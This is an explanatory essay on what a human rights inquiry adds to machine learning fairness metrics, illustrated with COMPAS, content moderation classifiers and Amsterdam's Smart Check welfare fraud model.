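# What a human rights inquiry adds to machine learning fairness methods

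## Two ways to examine a system: fairness metrics and human rights

Public bodies and companies use machine learning models to decide whom to check for fraud, which applicants to interview and which online posts to take down. These models learn patterns from past records and use them to score new cases. Their decisions and mistakes can burden some groups more than others, and a field called algorithmic fairness has developed over roughly the past decade to measure and reduce those differences. Human rights law is older and much broader. It limits what states, and to a lesser degree companies, may do to people, and courts and other bodies hear complaints about violations.

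Researchers, judges and campaign groups have applied both approaches to the same kinds of system, but it is less clear how much a human rights inquiry adds to fairness metrics. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) listed this among the tasks for future research, asking what a human rights inquiry into machine learning fairness would reveal that existing methods do not. The question came from inside the field, as the four researchers worked at Google Research, Hugging Face, the DAIR institute and DeepMind. They wanted researchers to focus less on machines and their biases and more on people and the risks to their rights. They sketched how this might work for the moderation of online posts but left the general question open.

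They also reviewed 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAT* (now called FAccT), a leading conference on fairness in computing, and found only one research paper and two tutorials that engaged with human rights scholarship. Twelve more papers used the phrase "human rights" without discussing it further. By contrast, three of the five sets of civil society AI principles in a survey they cite had already explicitly adopted a human rights framework.

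One conference over two years is a small and now dated sample. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, lists a good deal of later work that connects fairness metrics with European non-discrimination law. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, cites human rights scholarship on a Dutch welfare fraud system, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) cites a review of statistical tests from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, but citing such work falls well short of conducting a human rights inquiry. Much of the legal work also concerns only the right not to suffer discrimination, probably because that right most resembles a metric.

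### What a fairness metric measures

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag people for a fraud check. Each person either has committed fraud or has not, and the model either flags that person or does not. Counting the people in each of these four combinations gives the confusion matrix.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No fraud | True negatives (TN) | False positives (FP) |
| Fraud | False negatives (FN) | True positives (TP) |

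A fairness metric compares a number calculated from these counts across groups. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) gives formulas for most of the common metrics. In the table, N is the number of people in the group.

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / N | Share of the group that truly has the property |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | Share of the group that the model flags |
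| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of true cases that the model catches |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Among people the model should not flag, the share it flags |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP / (FP + TP) | Among people the model flags, the share it should have left alone |
| False positive share | FP / N | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group |

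Statistical parity requires the selection rate to be the same in every group: P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B). Anyone with a list of decisions can check it without knowing who committed fraud. A looser version follows the four-fifths rule from American disparate impact law, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Carey and Wu note that an employer can still pass the test by choosing carefully among the applicants from one group and at random among those from the other.

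The three measures of wrong flags are easy to confuse, and they matter to different people. An honest claimant cares about the false positive rate, which is her chance of being wrongly flagged for a check. The agency cares about the false discovery rate, which is the share of checks that find nothing wrong. The false positive share is the proportion of a whole community that has been investigated needlessly. The agency can calculate the false discovery rate from its own case files, but the false positive rate also requires information about people it never checked, which usually means checking a random sample.

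All of these are averages, and Carey and Wu warn that they guarantee something only to the "average" member of a group. Individual fairness is an attempt to do better. It requires the model to treat similar people similarly, or in symbols

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d is the distance between two people x and y for the purpose at hand, and D is the distance between the ways the model M treats them. The difficulty is all in d. Somebody has to decide what makes two benefit claimants alike, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the point that a measure of similarity which reflects past privilege will reproduce the old unfairness.

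Counterfactual fairness asks whether this same person would have had the same prediction if he or she had belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ[A←a] = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←b] = 1 | X = x, A = a).

Here A is the group, X is everything else on file about the person, and Ŷ[A←b] is the prediction the predictive model would have made had A been b. A person born into another group might also have had a different address, school and income, and changing only the group field in the database before running the predictive model again would miss those differences. The test therefore needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. Analysts who use different causal models can reach different verdicts on the same system.

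### What a bias audit does

A bias audit examines one system and its records for differences of this sort. The auditor has to choose which groups to compare, what score counts as a flag, what counts as the truth, and which measures to report. Either the system's owner or an outsider may carry out the audit.

The best-known outside audit is of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published it in 2016, using records from Broward County, Florida. According to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating, and that black defendants who did reoffend were only about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that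 among defendants with a high-risk rating, about the same share reoffended whatever their race. In the terms used here, ProPublica found unequal false positive rates and Northpointe found equal false discovery rates.

Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova used the same data, on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, to show that one finding followed from the other.

### Why equal precision can mean unequal error

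The proof takes a few lines. A group of N people with base rate p contains pN true cases, and the model catches TPR × pN of them. If a share FDR of all flags is wrong, there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong flags for every right one. The number of false positives is therefore

FP = TPR × pN × FDR/(1 − FDR).

The people whom the model ought to leave alone number (1 − p)N. Dividing by that gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

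Chouldechova writes the same equation using the positive predictive value (1 − FDR) and the false negative rate (1 − TPR). If two groups have the same FDR and TPR but different base rates, only the first factor on the right-hand side differs, so their false positive rates must differ.

Take two groups of 1,000 people. In both, the model catches 80% of the fraud and half of its flags are wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
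|---|---|---|
| People who committed fraud | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Of those, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Honest people | 800 | 900 |
| Of those, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |
| Selection rate | 32% | 16% |
| False positive share | 16% | 8% |

A flag is equally reliable in the two groups, but an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to be checked needlessly as an honest person in the other group.

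The agency can equalise the false positive rates if it gives something else up. If it sets the rate at 8.9% in both groups and keeps the false discovery rate at 50%, it can catch only about 71 of the 200 fraud cases in group A, down from 160. Alternatively, it can let the rate in group B rise to 20% while still catching 80% of the fraud there. This helps nobody in group A, and it raises the number of honest people in group B who face a check from 80 to 180, so that 69% of the flags in that group are wrong.

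A useful model avoids the conflict only if its groups have equal base rates or it never flags anyone wrongly. COMPAS met neither condition. In the Broward County data, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal false discovery rates guaranteed that some other error measure would be unequal. The base rate in a dataset also depends on what the authorities noticed, so an agency that has always checked group A more closely will have found more fraud in group A.

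Chouldechova also showed how these errors affect penalties. If everyone with a high-risk rating receives a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one, the expected difference in penalty between innocent people in the two groups is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. Suppose our agency stops payments for six weeks whenever the model flags someone. Honest people in group A would then lose an average of 1.2 weeks of benefit and those in group B about 0.53 weeks, a gap of nearly five days.

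This arithmetic does not determine which measure should be equal. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Meding describes a practical danger called fairness hacking, in which a developer can report whichever of several incompatible metrics makes the model look good.

### Whom the human rights instruments bind

A rights-based inquiry examines a system against legal standards, and those standards do not all bind the same bodies.

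| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) | All states | A declaration of the UN General Assembly, not a treaty |
| The two International Covenants of 1966, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights | States that have ratified them | Binding treaties |
| European Convention on Human Rights (1950) | Member states of the Council of Europe | Binding; individuals can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg |
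| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law | Binding; scholars dispute its effect between private parties |
| EU equality directives | Member states and, through national law, employers and sellers of goods and services | Binding within the fields and protected grounds they list |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) | States and companies | Not binding in themselves |

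Prabhakaran and colleagues treat the Declaration and the Covenants as part of customary international law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have ratified. Lawyers accept this more readily for some provisions than for others.

In practice, the difference between states and companies matters most. *The Toronto Declaration*, a 2018 statement by Amnesty International and Access Now on machine learning and equality, distinguishes states' obligations to protect and promote rights from companies' responsibility to respect them. Companies are supposed to meet this responsibility through due diligence, by looking for likely harms, preventing them and accounting for what they did. A state that buys its model from a contractor keeps all its own obligations. Someone complaining about a private company will usually need a more specific law, such as an equality directive or a data protection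 statute.

### The questions a rights-based inquiry asks

Courts differ in detail, but for most rights the inquiry runs through the same questions in roughly the same order.

1. Who are the rights-holders?
2. Which of their rights does the system affect, and who is the duty-bearer?
3. Does the interference have a clear legal basis?
4. Does it pursue a legitimate aim?
5. Is it necessary for that aim?
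6. Is it proportionate?
7. Does it discriminate?
8. What remedy do people have?

The opening question of a human rights inquiry changes which people are considered. Prabhakaran and colleagues separate rights-holders from stakeholders, a looser category of anyone with an interest in the system, including the company that runs it. For the fraud model, the rights-holders include honest people wrongly flagged, who appear in the metrics as false positives. They also include the guilty, who are entitled to a fair procedure, and everybody whose records the agency fed into the model. This last group includes the true negatives, who count as successes in the confusion matrix even though the state has searched their private data.

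For privacy in Europe, the middle of the list comes from Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere only "in accordance with the law" and where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of a list of purposes, among them public safety, the prevention of crime and the country's economic wellbeing. The Council of Europe has a handbook that sets these out as stages. (Not every right works this way. The ban on torture allows no justification at all.)

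According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), a law must be accessible, clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities may use it, and equipped with safeguards against arbitrary use. A statute that only mentions the subject is therefore not a sufficient legal basis. In Vukota-Bojić v. Switzerland (2016), an insurance company had put a woman under surveillance after an accident, and the court found a violation because the provisions behind the surveillance lacked clarity and precision. The court can find a violation on this ground alone, without considering aims or necessity or comparing one group with another.

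The government must show a legitimate aim, and it seldom loses on this point. The court usually deals with it briefly. Preventing benefit fraud would almost certainly count as a legitimate aim.

Most of the argument is about necessity and proportionality. Judges ask whether the measure serves its aim, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the gain outweighs the interference. How strictly they review these questions depends on the margin of appreciation, the Strasbourg court's term for the room it leaves to national authorities. The margin is wide on social and economic policy, where the court generally accepts the legislature's choice unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It is much narrower for differences in treatment based on certain grounds, such as sex or ethnic origin. Meding stresses that fundamental rights are not quantifiable and that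 courts have to balance them case by case. A computer scientist may reasonably find that unsatisfying, since two courts can weigh the same facts differently.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The question about discrimination is the closest to fairness research. The law has two main forms of discrimination, and neither requires intent. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. A fraud model that takes ethnic origin as an input and raises the score for one origin may be an example. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. This may be the case for a model that uses postcodes and, as a result, sends most of its checks to a district where one minority lives.

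The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) reduces the test to two questions. Has the state treated people in relevantly similar situations differently, or failed to treat people in relevantly different situations differently? If so, is there an objective justification, meaning a legitimate aim and means reasonably proportionate to it? Article 14 applies only to the enjoyment of other Convention rights, but an applicant need not prove that the state has also violated one of those rights. EU law is stricter on direct discrimination, which the equality directives permit only under narrow exceptions, while a defendant can justify indirect discrimination on general grounds.

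One of the leading cases concerned a tool similar to a scoring model. In D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic (2007), schools used intelligence tests to decide which children to send to special schools, and a disproportionate number of Roma children went there. The designers had built the tests with the majority population in mind, and nobody considered the Roma children's circumstances when interpreting the results. The court found indirect discrimination. A good fairness researcher could have reported both the unequal placement rates and the flaw in the tests, and would have called the flaw measurement bias.

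Other cases fit a metric less well. In S.A.S. v. France (2014), the court accepted that a ban on covering the face in public had specific negative effects on Muslim women who wished to wear the full veil, but held that the ban was justified. In Thlimmenos v. Greece (2000), by contrast, the court found a violation because the state had treated everyone with a serious criminal record alike. Greek law barred them all from becoming chartered accountants, including a man whose offence was refusing, on religious grounds, to wear a military uniform.

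In law, statistics serve mainly as evidence. In Hoogendijk v. the Netherlands (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that once an applicant shows, from undisputed official statistics, that a neutral rule affects a clearly higher percentage of women than men, the government must prove that objective factors unrelated to sex explain the difference. The Handbook on European non-discrimination law, in *Role of statistics and other data*, adds that courts do not seem to have set a strict numerical threshold. So false positive rates of 20% for one group and 8.9% for another might well be enough to require an agency to explain the difference, but the agency may have a good explanation.

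### What an inquiry could add

*Governance with teeth* (2019), a paper by the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19, argues that technical fairness work does not settle basic questions about who owes fair treatment to whom and how a person can challenge a decision. One of its examples is face recognition, where equal accuracy for every group would not show whether the technology threatens privacy. A rights-based inquiry might contribute four things to the study of a given system.

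- A harm that the metrics miss, such as the loss of privacy for everyone in the dataset, whatever their group.
- A question that the metrics do not ask, such as whether any law permits the agency to run the model.
- A standard for judging a disparity once somebody has measured it. Objective justification is the obvious candidate.
- A procedure, such as a burden of proof that moves to the agency, or a remedy for the person whose payments stopped.

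Comparing a human rights inquiry with a single metric would unfairly favour the inquiry, because good fairness research has never consisted only of metrics. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, which is partly a defence of metrics, says that they cannot replace judgments about justification and remedies. Any competent auditor could also adopt some of what human rights advocates propose. For instance, Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that the Universal Declaration names religion and language alongside race and sex, while fairness research has mostly followed American law and concentrated on race and gender. The criticism is reasonable, but an auditor with the right data could meet it by testing for religion and language too.

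A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which Carey and Wu describe, shows how much fairness research can find without human rights law. The study examined a tool that American health systems applied to roughly 200 million people a year to decide who should receive extra care. The tool predicted what a patient would cost and used that as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients face more barriers to treatment and so tend to cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by questioning what the model was trying to predict. An audit that accepted cost as the correct target could easily have missed it. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the tool selected for extra care, and would have made up 46.5% with the bias corrected.

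## Content moderation: mapping whose rights are at stake

Prabhakaran and colleagues worked out their approach most fully in an appendix on content moderation, which means deciding which posts an online platform should remove. They imagined a platform where people post text and read what others post, and used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to identify five groups whose rights were at risk.

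| Rights-holders | Who they are | Some of the rights at risk (article of the Declaration) |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | People who write posts | Opinion and expression (19), taking part in cultural life (27) |
| Addressees | People to whom the creator directs a post | Freedom from degrading treatment (5), security (3), health and well-being (25) |
| Audience | Other people on the platform who see the post | Receiving information and ideas (19), protection against incitement to discrimination (7) |
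| People referred to | People whom the post names or implies | Privacy and reputation (12), security (3), freedom from discrimination (2, 7) |
| Moderators | Workers who review posts | Just and favourable conditions of work (23) |

The platform's owner is only a stakeholder here, because nothing in the example threatens its human rights.

### The four scenarios

In the first scenario, somebody publishes a harmful post and nobody intervenes. The creator is exercising freedom of expression. If the post reveals private details about a named person, it puts that person's privacy at risk. If it spreads dangerous misinformation about a community, it may put the security of everyone in that community at risk. An addressee may also need protection from audience members stirred up by the post.

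The platform then installs a model that removes toxic posts. Most removals may be correct and protect people, but every removal limits what creators can say and what the audience can read. A false positive imposes these limits without protecting anyone, and a false negative leaves people as exposed to the toxic post as they were without the model.

In the third scenario, the model is biased. It gives higher toxicity scores to posts that contain certain words or features of certain dialects, so harmless posts by or about some groups disappear more often.

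Finally, the platform uses the model to flag posts and leaves the decision to human moderators. They can correct the model's mistakes, although people tend to defer to a machine's suggestion. If moderators review the highest-scoring posts first, a model that exaggerates the toxicity of posts about one group could even bring that group faster protection, because moderators see those posts sooner. Moderators also spend their days reading distressing material, which puts their own rights as workers at risk.

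### How to test a toxicity classifier for bias

To illustrate the third scenario, Prabhakaran and colleagues used scores from Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. "I am a deaf person" scored 0.44 and "I am a person" scored 0.08. Both sentences also appear in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), so the example is probably at least six years old. Jigsaw will end the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

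Whether a gap in scores leads to a gap in removals depends on the website's threshold. A website that removes everything scoring above 0.5 would keep both sentences, while one that removes everything above 0.4 would remove only the first.

Researchers have two standard tests for this kind of bias. The simpler one is to change only the identity term in a sentence and compare the scores. It is a version of the counterfactual fairness test, and it is much easier to run on sentences than on benefit claimants, because the sentence is the model's only input. The auditor still has to avoid sentences whose meaning changes with the term, for instance because the new version evokes a stereotype.

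The other test compares the model's false positive rates between groups, using posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. The groups may be the people the posts mention or the people who wrote them. Writers rarely state their dialect, so auditors often have to guess it. *How AI Fails* (2025), for example, compares 10,000 tweets in African American English with 10,000 in Standard American English, using only tweets whose dialect an earlier statistical model had classified with more than 80% confidence.

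The labels can be biased as well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. When Sap's team told human annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. An audit that treats labels made without considering dialect as the truth would therefore count some of the model's mistakes as correct.

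### What recent tests have found

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on five commercial moderation services in 2024, using more than five million queries. Replacing a majority term with "gay" raised the hate speech score by 0.24 on average. One dataset contained 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's text moderation service labelled 385 of the 400 as toxic. The services also tended to flag counter-speech (replies that challenge hate) and slurs that members of a group use among themselves.

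Newer systems built on large language models have similar problems. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three "guardrail" models, which screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. These are selection rates for sentences that had already set off at least one simpler filter, so they don't measure how much of the difference was error. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that hints about a speaker's ethnicity or dialect could reverse a language model's classification of the same message, though larger models were more robust. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) found that seven systems rated identical content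 differently.

Sabadin and colleagues measured false positives and false negatives in eleven languages. Their results for the larger of two Qwen3Guard models show what can go wrong when an audit reports only false positives.

| Language | Harmless posts flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

Of the eleven languages, Hindi has the lowest false positive rate, but its speakers also get the least protection, because the model misses more than three quarters of the hateful posts that contain no slurs or swearing. The absolute numbers probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary posts, because the harmless examples were designed to resemble hate and the model was built to screen chatbot requests. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds safety systems. But none of this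 explains the large differences between languages.

### What the map adds

If the platform wrongly removes "I am a deaf person", the confusion matrix shows one false positive, but the removal harms several parties. The creator loses a chance to speak. Deaf people in general become a little less visible, which Prabhakaran and colleagues connect to public ignorance about disability and to worse attitudes. The audience, which may include other deaf people looking for company or advice, loses something it had a right to read.

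The map also helps distinguish biases that look alike in the data. Perspective gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. If a platform removes too many posts about a singer, it harms the people who write about that singer, and they are unlikely to share a protected ground. A bias against African American English directly harms the people who speak it, affecting both their freedom of expression and their right to equal treatment. A gap in false positive rates that might only be a nuisance in the first case could be unlawful discrimination in the second.

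A good fairness researcher would have found a fair amount of this without a human rights inquiry. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, discuss both the people silenced by wrongful removals and the people left unprotected by missed hate speech, without using a human rights framework. The audience and the moderators are easier to overlook. Measures of a classifier's accuracy don't include the hours moderators spend reading abuse.

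Both approaches face the same difficulty when a fix for one group harms another. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) describes two attempts to reduce false positives for African American English that instead raised false positives for the dialect more common among white Americans. The more common conflict is between people who post and people who need protection. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.2% and missed 51.9%.

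Imagine a forum that receives 100,000 posts of this kind, 1% of them hateful, and removes whatever its tool flags.

| | Perspective | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed | 1,188 | 7,128 |
| Hateful posts removed | 246 | 481 |

By switching to Amazon, the forum would remove about 25 more harmless posts for every additional hateful post it caught. If half the posts were hateful, as in the test data, it would catch about four more hateful posts for every additional harmless post it removed. A judge deciding whether the switch was proportionate would want these numbers, so the metrics are useful to the rights analysis. The map adds information about who each kind of error would harm, but it does not provide a way to weigh the harm to a silenced creator against the harm to an unprotected addressee.

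Prabhakaran and colleagues say that their example is "not meant as a blueprint", and they leave the balancing of rights to whoever runs the platform. Because the example is hypothetical, they did not need evidence that anyone's rights had been harmed. Some of the entries also apply rights too broadly. For instance, an insulting post is listed under "degrading treatment", a term courts reserve for quite severe abuse. Courts would be more likely to treat such a post as a matter of private life or reputation.

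Sometimes the conflict is within one group of rights-holders. Stranisci and colleagues had two annotators decide whether to remove certain sentences and give their reasons. In 41 cases the annotators wanted to remove a sentence because it treated sex workers as commodities, and in 22 they wanted to keep one because removal would make sex workers less visible. Two student annotators are too few to represent any group's views, but adding "sex workers" to a list of rights-holders does not resolve this disagreement.

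### How the Oversight Board decided a real case

The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2021) shows how one body makes the final decision. Meta (then called Facebook), which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Board to review its moderation, though the Board is not a court. It applies the company's own rules alongside international human rights law, through the UN Guiding Principles.

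In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram as part of a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A model trained to detect nudity removed the post. The company's rules allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness, but the system failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Oversight Board took the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed and examined the removal as a restriction on freedom of expression under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

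The first test was legality, and the rules were too unclear to pass it. Facebook's Community Standards contained the breast cancer exception, but Instagram's own guidelines did not mention it, and the company had not told users which set of rules took precedence.

The company had a stronger case on legitimate aim. It said its nudity policy helped keep out child abuse images and intimate pictures shared without consent. The Board accepted this as protecting the rights of others, though it noted that separate rules already banned both kinds of image.

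On necessity and proportionality, the Board held that removing information of public interest without cause could not be proportionate. It accepted that a platform of this size needs automation to find images that may break its rules, but it objected to automated removal without safeguards, such as regular checks on the system's mistakes and an appeal to a human.

On discrimination, the Board also said that inaccurate enforcement would probably affect women more, because the nudity rule treated male and female nipples differently. It inferred this from the rule and had no error rates to support it. On remedy, it pointed out that the campaign had ended by the time the company restored the post. The company had not told users when a machine removed their posts, and some of them might have been unable to appeal to a human.

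A bias audit could have found the technical fault, perhaps faster. An auditor who ran a few hundred medical images through the model would have seen that it flagged too many, and could have measured the effect on women that the Board only inferred. But examining the model's output would not have revealed the contradiction between the two sets of rules or the missing appeal. The Board also recommended a statistical check. It told the company to audit a representative sample of automated removals and publish the share that human reviewers later reversed, which is close to a false discovery rate.

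This was an easy case, however. The company had already admitted its mistake, its own rules allowed the post, and nobody's safety depended on the removal. The Board's three tests structured the argument and put the burden of justification on the company. They would not have produced such a clear answer if, for example, a reclaimed slur had upset some members of the group it describes.

The Board's power is limited too. According to Quartz (2026), its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but Meta only has to respond to its policy recommendations. Meta also funds the Board, whose co-chair, Paolo Carozza, writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money is now secure through 2028. The ruling did have some practical effect. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that engineers improved the detection of text about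 breast cancer in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed. The figure does not show how many of those posts stayed up, and the extra reviews mean more work for moderators.

### Four objections to human rights as a basis

Some critics doubt that human rights are a suitable foundation for this kind of work, and Prabhakaran and colleagues respond to four objections.

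Marxist scholars and more recent critics, such as the historian Samuel Moyn, object that the language of rights handles collective goods and the distribution of wealth poorly. Another objection is that human rights are too human-centred and neglect animals and other things of value. Prabhakaran and colleagues give much the same reply to both, that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient. To the second objection, they add that AI research needs to give more attention to people, citing a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology that found little discussion of why the bias was harmful or to whom.

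This reply works, but if rights cover only the most basic claims, a platform could respect all of them and still have a poor public debate, or spend nearly all its moderation budget on English. Discrimination law might address the neglect of other languages if their speakers belong to protected groups, but it has little to offer on the quality of debate. Human-centredness matters less here, since all the parties to a moderation dispute are people.

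The objection from cultural relativism is harder to answer. Societies disagree about what counts as a violation, so a single standard for a global platform may impose one society's values on the rest. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's view that human rights are "relatively universal", a minimal response to threats that modern institutions pose everywhere. They also point to support for these rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought, and suggest treating the rights as a baseline on which communities can build.

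A related complaint is that human rights are a Western product, or even a tool of neo-imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western governments have sometimes used them as such a tool. But the Declaration's drafting committee included members from China, Chile, Lebanon and India, and anti-colonial movements later invoked the same rights against Western powers. This is a good answer to the complaint about origins, because people with strong reason to reject the doctrine as foreign chose to use it.

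A human rights approach does less to answer the relativist, because most moderation disputes are about details. People in Brazil and Saudi Arabia may both endorse freedom of expression and still disagree about an uncovered breast in a medical photograph. Somebody must decide how much room to leave for local standards. The European Court of Human Rights does this through its margin of appreciation, but a global platform has no equivalent court that everyone accepts. Prabhakaran and colleagues' conference poster about the paper lists relativism and enforceability as limitations.

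## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for a closer look. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam's officials thought they could do better. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), they consulted experts and welfare recipients, tested the model for bias and tried to remove what they found.

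Amsterdam checked its welfare fraud model for bias and let outsiders see the results, which makes it a harder case for a human rights inquiry than a system nobody has checked. Such access is unusual, and *Applied and Filtered* notes that there are still few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city released its code and documents as soon as the newsroom's journalists asked for them in 2023. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which sets out the analysis, acknowledges that this meant trusting the city's numbers and that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

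### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigated, and avoid bias. One internal document projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

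Investigators could ask for applicants' bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. An investigation could also delay payments that applicants badly needed. According to the city's figures, more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that lets people see how it arrives at a score. It learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

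risk score = σ(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)).

Each x is one fact about the applicant, each f is the curve for that fact, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. Smart Check had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.

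They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It learned to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label that is broader than fraud and, as the city admitted, open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to apply that label to foreigners, the model could learn to do the same. The training cases were also unlike ordinary applications. More than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

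Employees decided what happened to a flagged application. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public register of government algorithms), one employee checked whether the flag was justified, another carried out any investigation, and a third made the final decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

### What the first model's numbers imply

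Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the four measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more often wrong.

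The figures also reveal the base rates. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is not investigation-worthy, so

p = 1 − (false positive share / false positive rate).

This gives 1 − 17.68/43.88, or about 60%, for non-Dutch applicants and 1 − 13.70/25.86, or about 47%, for Dutch applicants. The rest of the confusion matrix follows, here for 1,000 people in each group.

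| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 597 | 470 |
| Of those, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 403 | 530 |
| Of those, flagged | 177 | 137 |

Lighthouse Reports does not state which of its three sets of totals this example comes from: the training and test data, a trial run without consequences for applicants, or the live pilot. The training and test data seem more likely, because the example's base rates are 47% and 60%, and more than half of the cases in that data were investigation-worthy. However, the ratio between the two false positive shares is 1.29, close to the 30% difference that Lighthouse reports for the trial run. In any case, these percentages do not describe what happened to ordinary applicants in the pilot.

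The formula from the first section, FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR, shows why the measures disagree. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants was 1.70 times the rate for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants' higher base rate contributed a factor of 1.67, the model's higher true positive rate for them (59% against 44%) contributed a factor of 1.33, and their lower false discovery rate contributed a factor of 0.76. So most of the gap in false positive rates comes from the labels caseworkers gave each group. An auditor with only these numbers could not tell whether non-Dutch applicants made more errors or caseworkers judged them more harshly.

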